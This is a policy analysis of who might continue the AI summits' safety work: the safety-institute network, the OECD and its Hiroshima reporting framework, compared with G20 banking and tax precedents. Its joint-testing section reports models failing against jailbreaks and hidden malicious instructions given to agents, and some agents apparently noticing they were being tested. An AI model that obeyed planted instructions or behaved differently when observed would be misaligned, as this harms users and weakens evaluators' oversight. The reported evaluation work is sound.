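Bengio's review, which he still leads, has lasted longest in something like its original form. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further reports. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, assesses what AI systems can do, the risks they create and how people might manage those risks, according to *International AI Safety Report published*, a note by the law firm Wiggin.

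The arrangement shared most of the features that made the Washington actions work. One person was responsible, a government supplied the staff, and the next summit served as a deadline. The job was also easier than writing rules. Britain's statement limited the report to summarising existing research and ruled out policy recommendations, so countries could support it without agreeing on what to do. The Board must also identify what action is needed and oversee it.

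There were also institutes to carry on the testing. The UK institute could start at once, and at Seoul the ministers asked it and its counterparts to work on shared data and guidelines. By the end of 2024 the institutes had a network for doing some of this work together, though each government still decided what its own institute could test and on what terms.

### Work that nobody picked up

Nobody was officially responsible for checking whether companies kept their Seoul commitments, but a civil society group did some of the checking. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the group's tracker. After the February 2025 deadline, the tracker showed that six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

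An outside group can read a company's safety framework and see what is missing. The group will find it much harder to learn whether the company has run the tests it promised, or whether a model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds. Bank supervisors can demand that kind of information, and the other members of the Basel Committee review the supervisors' rules. The companies that made commitments at Seoul promised to share sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but left themselves room to decide when this was appropriate.

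No one was made responsible for the ministers' thresholds either. The UK Government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". Nine months later, the Paris statement contained neither proposals for thresholds nor an explanation of what had happened to them. Individual governments or institutes may have done useful work on thresholds in between, but they had no duty to present it in Paris.

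The G20's London progress report included a table with a row for every action agreed in Washington, even those with no progress to record. A blank cell is embarrassing, and people at the next meeting can see from it what to ask about. None of the AI summit declarations came with such a table.

### Was there a designated successor?

No leaders' text from the AI summits names one body to continue all the work on safety, but some of that work continued. The scientific review had a chair and a secretariat, and the institutes handled testing. The lack of a designated successor mattered most for agreeing on limits and checking promises, the tasks most likely to cause disputes between governments and companies.

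A month before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that attention to the summits might fade and their focus drift. The memo came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Its thirty authors knew the summits well and included Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees, and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on Bletchley as the prime minister's AI adviser. Their praise for the first two summits is therefore partly a judgement of their own work, though they also describe the weaknesses in detail.

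They set out three kinds of secretariat:

| Option | How it works | Advantages | Drawbacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host does most of the work, perhaps with the previous and next hosts | Cheap and flexible | Patchy records, lost knowledge | G7 and G20 |
| Hybrid | A small core team stays for several summits, and the host still shapes the agenda | Some institutional memory, and room to grow | Needs continuing money and coordination | The OECD's support for the G20 |
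| Formal secretariat | A permanent, independent body has its own staff | Strongest continuity, able to track commitments | Expensive and difficult to negotiate | UN Secretariat |

Velasco and colleagues recommended the hybrid. They worried that a formal secretariat would reduce flexibility too much, and that some countries might not trust the organisation hosting it. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD.

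They also proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI, with membership limited by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities or its authority over leading developers. Their provisional list had the EU and fifteen countries, including China and the United States. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. A committee of the track's members would set its agenda and keep a multi-year plan. The second track would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public, with the host choosing the topics.

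The split was supposed to stop each new host from pushing safety aside. A host could still hold its own summit on jobs or development, but the first track would continue alongside it. Members would meet between the annual summits to discuss technical questions and review progress on earlier commitments. Under the memo's timetable, governments would choose the next three hosts and start on the secretariat within six months, then agree on standard procedures for handovers between hosts.

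The memo also gives a good reason for not having done this earlier, which is that informality had helped to win support. Countries could join without giving up much control, and a host had more reason to commit its leaders' time to a summit it could shape. Too many rules might have kept some governments away. Velasco and colleagues add that the determination of particular leaders in Britain and France may explain some of the early success, so it is hard to know how much informality helped.

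The G20 shows that a summit can stay informal while another body carries on its work. It uses the lightest of the three options, but the Financial Stability Board continues its financial work. Even the memo's formal secretariat would do less than the Board. It could remind ministers that their threshold proposals were due, but somebody else would have to write them. The memo suggested regular contact with the institute network for technical knowledge, but did not suggest that the network write the proposals.

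Eighteen months later, the update *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that the summits still had informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas driven by their hosts. It judged that this limited the summits' long-term effect on policy. Governments had made progress on at least one recommendation by announcing hosts through 2028. The update again argued for two tracks, along with a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits. It also noted that the United Nations now had its own dialogue on AI governance.

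### A forum that was never going to write rules

Some of these critics may expect too much of the summits. The hosts never set out to build a regulator, and the Bletchley Declaration accepts that countries' approaches will differ. Even the 2025 memo describes the series as a forum for dialogue and consensus, without the UN's decision-making authority or the G20's influence over economic policy. On this view, a summit succeeds if it gets leaders and companies to take a subject seriously, and other institutions can take on the remaining work.

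The officials who ran the governance working group for Paris took a similar approach. The group brought together 29 countries, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups for seven months. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier explain that "governance" could include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as regulation. They wanted countries to agree on what needed governing before designing a framework for it. That order is reasonable for a technology whose risks governments still disagree about, whereas financial regulators had decades of bank failures to learn from by 2008.

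The group also compiled a review of existing AI governance schemes, based on what the organisations running them reported. The group's rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify" the information. The same problem left the Seoul commitments without an official check.

The AI summits were never supposed to make rules, but that leaves open the question of a successor. G20 leaders did not write the bank capital rules either, but they had other bodies to do it. The AI ministers at Seoul also set themselves a task and a date, so asking what became of that task holds them to their own standard.

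The hosts' freedom also meant that the summits' emphasis kept changing. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* sums up the sequence: existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. All are legitimate subjects for a summit, but a task that takes three or four years, as the bank surcharge did even before it began to take effect, is unlikely to survive so many changes unless somebody else is working on it.

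### Geneva and after

Switzerland offered to host the next summit while its president, Guy Parmelin, was in New Delhi. Officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to fit the country's neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). The summit will take place sixteen months after New Delhi's. The first two summits were less than seven months apart, and each gap since has been longer than the last.

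The theme of the Swiss summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with priorities covering the opportunities of AI and its responsible and safe use. In August 2026 the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced that Fabiola Gianotti would be the government's delegate. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025, so she has managed long technical projects for many governments at once. Two federal departments are organising the summit, and governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in consultations beforehand.

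The August announcement allows the programme to change as AI develops. It does not include a permanent secretariat, a review of the Seoul commitments or a new date for the threshold proposals.

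## The network of AI safety institutes as a possible successor

In 2008, G20 leaders could enlarge an existing technical body, the Financial Stability Forum, which was a small group of experts without legal powers. The institute network is a similar group. It grew out of the Seoul summit, and its members already test AI models.

### From Seoul to San Diego

The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 left open what the network would do. In the statement published by the UK Government, they wrote that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together, and that they intended to promote international standards. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the statement gave the institutes no specific goals or ways of working.

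The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed it. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

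In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". They started with the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the launch came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia and Canada later led the writing of a research agenda on that subject, which the network published when its directors met in July 2025.

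The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same. The trade news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The new name fits the network's joint work, which had been mostly about testing methods from the beginning.

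Earlier in 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to work on security and help industry develop voluntary standards. Both still test AI and belong to the network. But NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so American support for binding common rules looks unlikely.

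### The guidance of 2026

UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. The agreed points were fairly general, such as that evaluators should decide what they are testing for, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. The open questions were harder. For example, the members had not settled how much an evaluator should publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

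They met again in Seoul in July, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers by individual institutes on three of the five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than just the models. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except on matters such as data about chemical or biological weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking what decision a test would inform.

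The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software, often another AI model, mark the answers. (NAAIMES is the initials of the network's new name.) It says that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is no longer useful for distinguishing the leading models if they all score near the top. A model may also score too well because its training data contained the questions, so evaluators can keep questions or answers private. The guide also advises them to compare the automatic marks with human marks on a sample.

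The guide does not cover several kinds of test, including human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These tests bear directly on help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight, the two dangers that ministers at Seoul gave as examples for their thresholds. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, so a government could use it to run a better test but would get little help in deciding which result was too dangerous.

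The members may cover some of these subjects later, and they plan to work next on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. But the first guide took twenty months from the launch. The Forum and the Board took somewhat less time to produce the standards on bankers' pay, a much more familiar subject.

### Three joint tests

The members have also tested models together to find out whether they would get the same results.

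| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, report of June 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agents, July 2025 | All members except the United States | Two unnamed models in each of two parts | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking puzzles |

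In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose well-known benchmarks because they were studying the testing process more than the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model's initial score was 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams then exchanged code and records of the model's answers. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

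On the reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The Americans spent more time refining theirs and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If a rule had required a score of at least 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

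*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two models in several languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and the other institutes helped to translate more than 6,000 prompts and judge the answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

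An AI model marked the same answers and disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese ones and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, they disagreed because the model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

Differences between national laws also complicated the testing. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Countries can therefore run the same tests correctly and still have good reasons to mark the answers differently.

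*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sets of experiments. In the set on fraud and data leaks, which Singapore led, two agents each attempted 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction. The larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language.

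Agents sometimes produced a safe result without recognising the danger. In Farsi, they often started a harmful task and then failed to operate the tools needed to finish it. The Canadian reviewers therefore expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A few agents also seemed to notice that the situation was artificial, which makes it harder to know what they would do in real life.

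Britain led the hacking part of the third joint testing exercise. Its institute ran the tests with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the Office's participation. The three gave two openly available models 40 professional-level puzzles from one benchmark and 79 tasks from another, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time.

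Most settings made little difference. Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text they could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Greater randomness in the answers hurt one model, although the report's analysis and summary differ on which one. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some scores may have been too low.

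South Korea and Singapore also jointly tested whether agents leak data in customer service and office work, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

The exercises suggest that countries could plausibly agree on how to measure a model, but only with a lot of shared work. The pilot teams met every week to compare results on one model. The bank surcharge also depends on common measurement, but the Basel Committee could add up the value of banks' loans and securities in money, while nobody has a comparable unit for the harm an AI agent might do. The institutes did not intend to use any of these tests to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

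### The network beside the old Forum

The five parts of a handover are a basis for comparing the network with the Forum as it was just before the first G20 leaders' summit.

| Part | Forum before November 2008 | Institute network in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate with deadlines | A G7 request for a report by April 2008 | A statement of intent without deadlines |
| Standing body | Regular meetings and a small secretariat in Basel | Regular meetings, with Britain as coordinator |
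| Rule-writers | The main rule-writing committees had seats | Technical staff who write voluntary guidance |
| National authorities able to apply rules | Central banks, finance ministries and supervisors | The EU's AI Office; most other members have no such powers |
| Reporting back | To G7 ministers and central bank governors | To the public, with no fixed duty to report to leaders |

Leaders could quickly supply some of what is missing by asking the network for proposals by a certain date and putting them on the agenda of the next summit. Setting up a small secretariat would take longer but need not cost much.

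The institutes fall much further short of the Forum in legal power. The Forum's members included supervisors who could often order banks to follow its recommendations. In 2024, CSIS compared the planned functions of the AI institutes and found that only the EU's office would have a regulatory role. The others would mainly do research, run tests and publish guidance. Several were outside any ministry, including Singapore's, which was part of a university, and South Korea's, which belonged to a government-funded research institute.

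Most institutes therefore depend on developers for access to models. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute in 2024, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to working with it on tests. Such commitments can let a government examine a model early, but a company that volunteers access can also restrict it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". The paper is right that companies usually control access, but "entirely" is an overstatement because government institutes also test models.

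Money is a smaller problem than one might expect. In 2024 the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each, and most had annual budgets of around $10 million, although Britain's had about £50 million. CSIS expected the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to have about 50 people. The Board operates with fewer than 40, but it can leave most rule-writing to other committees, whereas the institutes' staff work primarily for their own governments.

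The network's membership also resembles that of the old Forum. Before its enlargement, the Forum had eight of the G20's 19 countries, while the network has seven, plus the European Union. China belonged to neither, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that it was absent from the network despite having attended the Bletchley summit.

The Financial Stability Forum admitted China within four months of the G20 leaders' request that it add more emerging economies. Members of the AI network would find it harder to agree to invite China. According to NIST, the United States takes part in the network to "counter authoritarian influence", among other aims. Without China, the members could still agree on tests for American and European models, but Chinese developers would have less reason to use those tests, and other governments might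 worry that the tests would hold back their own companies.

### Proposals for a larger role

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before the San Francisco launch, suggested that the network's members should not only exchange methods but also work towards consensus on some safety practices, especially the safety frameworks that many companies had promised at Seoul. Without a common standard, outsiders could know that two companies had kept their promises but not whether they were equally careful.

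CSIS proposed that the network's members meet about every six months and publish a research agenda. At the time, members made decisions by consensus or let each institute opt in. CSIS preferred to give more say to members that contributed more money, staff and expertise, which would probably have put the United States and Britain in charge. New members would have to show that they had something to contribute, and other countries could take part through partnerships with organisations such as the OECD or the G20.

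This would create two tiers of membership, much as the Board has full members and regional groups. It would keep the technical meetings small, but countries in the outer tier could reasonably object to standards they had little part in writing. CSIS also said openly that it wanted the network to extend American leadership, and Microsoft funded the paper.

The small secretariat that Velasco and colleagues proposed for the summits could also serve the network. It could keep a list of what leaders had asked the institutes to do and bring the institutes' proposals to ministers. That would give the network a way to reach governments without making it a large organisation.

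The network's guidance could also acquire legal force even though the network has no legal power. CSIS suggested in 2024 that the EU's AI Office might draw on the members' work in writing a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. According to NAAIMES, the EU code now requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guide gives advice on both. If the AI Office treated that advice as the normal way to meet the requirement, companies would have a strong reason to follow it. This is roughly how soft law works in banking, except that one regulator would apply the guidance instead of dozens.

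### Would the institutes lose cooperation?

The main argument against a larger role is that the institutes get access because they are not regulators. A developer may be willing to show an unreleased model to government scientists who will help find its faults. It has less reason to do so if those scientists can use the faults to block the release. The risk of losing access is greatest where no law requires it, which is the usual situation for the network's members. Governments might also become more cautious. The United States supports voluntary standards and could stop attending if the network tried to write binding ones.

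Sharing sensitive results is already difficult. CSIS warned that the law may prevent institutes from passing some information about models to one another. If an international decision depended on that information, companies and governments would have more reason to withhold it.

One organisation can do both research and regulation. CSIS compares the institutes with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Carmakers use good ratings in their advertising. The agency also sets compulsory safety standards and can order recalls, and carmakers still deal with it. Within the network, the EU's AI Office helped to run the hacking tests even though it has regulatory duties.

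These agencies, though, have legal powers, so companies could not avoid them even if they stopped cooperating. An institute given the duty to enforce rules but not the right to demand access could end up with poor information and little authority.

The institutes could avoid most of this problem if they only wrote the tests and governments decided which results are unacceptable. In banking, the Basel Committee did both jobs when it designed the surcharge. The AI institutes have the expertise to do the measuring, but most have no authority to set limits, so ministers would still need to decide who should propose the thresholds they promised at Seoul.

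## The OECD as a possible successor

The institute network has technical staff, but leaders have never given it a task with a deadline. G20 leaders have been giving the OECD work on tax since 2009, including tasks with deadlines, and the OECD already collects reports from AI companies at the G7's request.

### Tax havens and peer review

On the day of the London summit in April 2009, the OECD published a list of countries assessed against the international standard for exchanging tax information. Under that standard, a government that suspects a resident of hiding money abroad can ask the foreign tax authority for the records. The Global Forum, the tax transparency body that the OECD hosts, made the assessments.

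The G20 had endorsed the standard in 2004, so in London the leaders mainly added pressure. They called on all countries to adopt it and agreed to develop countermeasures against those that did not. They also wanted "objective peer reviews". Several jurisdictions had already made new commitments by the time the leaders issued their declaration.

The Global Forum's members began those reviews in 2010. They first checked whether a country's laws allowed it to collect and share the information, and then whether it did so in practice. Countries outside the OECD took part as equals, which made the process easier to defend because many of the places under review were small financial centres that didn't belong to the OECD.

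### Profit shifting and the minimum tax

The next job was to stop multinationals from recording profits in low-tax countries when they do most of their business elsewhere, a practice tax officials call base erosion and profit shifting. The G20 backed an OECD project on this in 2013, and OECD and G20 countries agreed on a first package of measures in 2015. A year later the OECD opened the work to other countries through a group called the Inclusive Framework. New members had to accept the existing package, but they had the same say as OECD countries in later decisions. The group now has 147 members, including China and India.

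The OECD's best-known product is the global minimum tax. More than 135 countries joined the agreement in 2021, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Multinationals with revenue above €750 million must pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate.

Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. Leaving some deductions aside, the group owes a top-up of 6%, or €6 million, to bring its rate to 15%. The low-tax country can collect the top-up itself. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if that country does not, other countries where the group operates can. A low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out, because the group pays 15% anyway and another government gets the top-up.

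By January 2026, more than 65 countries had begun to implement the global minimum tax agreement, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). Ireland, long a low-tax base for American companies, expects the tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

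### The exemption for American companies

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, objecting that it gave other countries power over American income. That June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt American companies. In return, Bessent got Republicans in Congress to drop a "revenge tax" from a bill, according to the trade news service TTNews.

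The G20 then asked the Inclusive Framework to design a way for the minimum tax to coexist with the American system. The framework's members adopted the arrangement on 5 January 2026, according to the Irish government's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026). American groups no longer face the two backup rules, which let the parent company's home country or other countries collect the top-up tax. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* dates the exemption from financial years beginning in 2026.

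If the group in the example were American, the low-tax country could still collect its €6 million. But if it didn't, no other country could collect the top-up under the backup rules, although the United States has its own minimum tax laws. Low-tax countries therefore have less reason than before to tax American companies at 15%. The package also includes a review of whether the arrangement is fair to all members, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

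In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges call the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. Their employer, the FACT Coalition, campaigns against tax havens and had little reason to favor the deal. The OECD kept 147 governments in one agreement after the United States, home to many of the largest multinationals, had withdrawn. But the agreement was based on an exemption that the G7 countries had already settled among themselves. The G20 has had similar trouble getting the United States to adopt Basel III.

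### The AI principles and the Global Partnership

The OECD began working on AI before the summits. Its 2019 AI Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and 46 governments had adopted the recommendation containing them by July 2021, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to regulation by the law firm White & Case. The OECD updated the principles in 2024 to account for generative AI.

The G20 based its own AI principles on the OECD's, also in 2019, so China and India accepted much of the content without belonging to the organisation that wrote it. The OECD wrote the text first and the G20 then took it up, which is the reverse of a handover. The text was also easy to accept, because a government can support broad aims such as safety, transparency and accountability without changing a law.

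In 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that France and Canada had announced in 2018 to support responsible development. The merged body kept the partnership's name, and the OECD provides its secretariat. Its members include India but not China. According to the OECD, ministers and other delegates at a meeting of the partnership wanted better data on computing capacity, more analysis of AI agents, and wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework.

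### The Hiroshima reporting framework

That framework has the clearest mandate of anything the OECD does on AI. At its 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the G7 began a process on advanced AI that led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code lists 11 actions, including managing risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

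The first version had 39 questions under seven headings. Companies had to explain, for example, how they test for risks, deal with security incidents, tell users that content comes from AI, and divide responsibility for risk among their staff. Their answers could be any length.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has tick-boxes as well as written answers and covers AI agents. It also separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 blog post, gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for reports to be included in the next full analysis.

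The table counts the reports on the OECD's website by the organisation's home country.

| Home country | 2025 | 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for the entire increase. It held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the new version, so government encouragement probably makes a difference even when reporting is voluntary.

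OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google reported in 2025. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI do not appear in either year. At the May launch, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, but only about 20 had used it by 19 November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not, although they can report at any time.

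No Chinese company has reported, and none based in China can under the present rules. To report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or has signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation. The Indian company Infosys qualifies and has reported twice.

### What the answers contain

The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was fairly positive. Some developers of highly capable models reported setting capability thresholds for adding safeguards. Several organisations found the exercise useful internally because their technical, legal and executive teams had to agree on who did what.

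Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research groups in Washington. They read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found most answers in the reports general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and many did not distinguish what they already did from what they were planning.

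The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Anthropic's report was 10 pages, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. A longer report was not necessarily more informative, because some large developers relied on links to their own policy documents. If a company later changes the linked page, readers can no longer see what it originally reported.

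Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Neither connection gave the contributors a reason to judge the companies harshly.

Version 2.0 has made reported practices easier to count. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight described assessments that went beyond the model, such as to the tools it can use and the data it can reach. This second figure is more worrying because an agent can do damage through an email account or a payment system even if the underlying model performs well in tests.

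### Does anyone check?

Under the rules in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. A notice beside the published reports says the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them.

Under the pilot rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. But no one inspects the companies, so the OECD would have to learn of any violation from a journalist, a whistleblower or another government.

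The participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. Their concern is valid while the answers go unchecked, because a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that concealed it. Independent checks would remove much of that problem. Bogen and colleagues proposed the smaller step of having companies disclose which parts of their reports an outsider had audited, who the auditor was and what they found.

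### Five parts of a handover

The OECD meets the conditions for a handover much better on tax than on AI.

| Part | OECD on tax | OECD on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate with deadlines | G20 requests for specific rules | A G7 request to monitor a voluntary code |
| Standing body | Permanent staff, plus the Inclusive Framework | Permanent staff, plus the Global Partnership |
| Rule-writers | National tax officials who negotiate detailed rules | Officials and experts who write principles and questionnaires |
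| National authorities able to apply the rules | Tax authorities | The EU's AI Office and few others |
| Reporting back | To G20 finance ministers | To the partnership's ministers and the public |

The OECD's clearest advantage is its staff. A new secretariat for the AI summits would have to find money, offices and people, while the OECD already has a team that works on AI all year. It also tracks national AI policies, monitors reports of AI incidents and publishes an index of how far countries have carried out its recommendation on AI.

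The OECD's experience of peer review would be harder to transfer. In the tax reviews, each government can show its laws and case files, whereas the Hiroshima reports come directly from companies. Few governments supervise AI developers, so most would have no supervision for others to review.

Another difficulty is the breadth of the OECD's AI work, which covers jobs, health, data, computing capacity and the use of AI by governments. The organisations that reported in 2026 include the Paris public transport operator and a Korean preparatory school, and the OECD designed the new version partly to attract small firms. That makes sense if the aim is to improve practice across the economy, but helping small firms fill in a questionnaire leaves staff less time to work on the thresholds for severe risk that ministers discussed at Seoul.

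Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that the summits were the only forum focused on the most capable AI systems, and counted the OECD among the broader initiatives that lacked this focus. Leaders could address this by asking the OECD to set up a separate group on frontier AI, much as the Inclusive Framework is separate from its other economic work. The OECD would still need either technical staff who could judge a dangerous-capability test or a formal arrangement with the institute network.

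### Could China and India join on an equal footing?

China and India are not OECD members, and the Oxford Martin memo warned that an OECD secretariat might reduce some countries' trust in the summits. The OECD's tax work offers a possible answer, because both countries already belong to its Inclusive Framework. India has also joined the Global Partnership, so China is the harder case.

Equal footing might be simpler for AI than for tax in one respect. A minimum tax needs very wide membership, since any country left out may become the next tax haven. Only a few countries have companies that develop frontier AI, so a group with China, the United States and a dozen others could cover most of the developers without needing 147 members. The countries left out could still fairly ask who represented their citizens.

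But China had more reason to join the tax work. Governments that cooperate on profit shifting can collect more revenue, and the top-up rules make it costly to stay out. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for governments of large markets to admit only models that had passed agreed tests, but most governments have no legal power to require such tests. Governments are also likely to guard sensitive test results more closely than tax records.

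Some governments doubt that countries really take part in the OECD's work on an equal footing. Countries that joined the tax work in 2016 had to accept a package that others had written, and in 2025 the G7 settled the American exemption before the Inclusive Framework worked out the details. The G20 also includes several countries outside the OECD, such as China, India and South Africa. Any task it gives the OECD therefore goes to an organization that answers to a different and generally richer group of governments.

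Developing countries now have an alternative in the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a tax convention intended to give them more influence. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a framework with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other on tax disputes. The negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that members of the Inclusive Framework have asked the OECD for a plan to continue its own work on taxing the digital economy.

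The two organisations may therefore write competing rules on the same subject. The OECD's supporters can reply that it has a working minimum tax while the UN is still drafting. But the UN negotiations show that not everyone is persuaded that the OECD is the right place to write global rules, even after ten years in which countries could take part on equal terms.

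## Proposals for a new AI board, and who has taken up the work since

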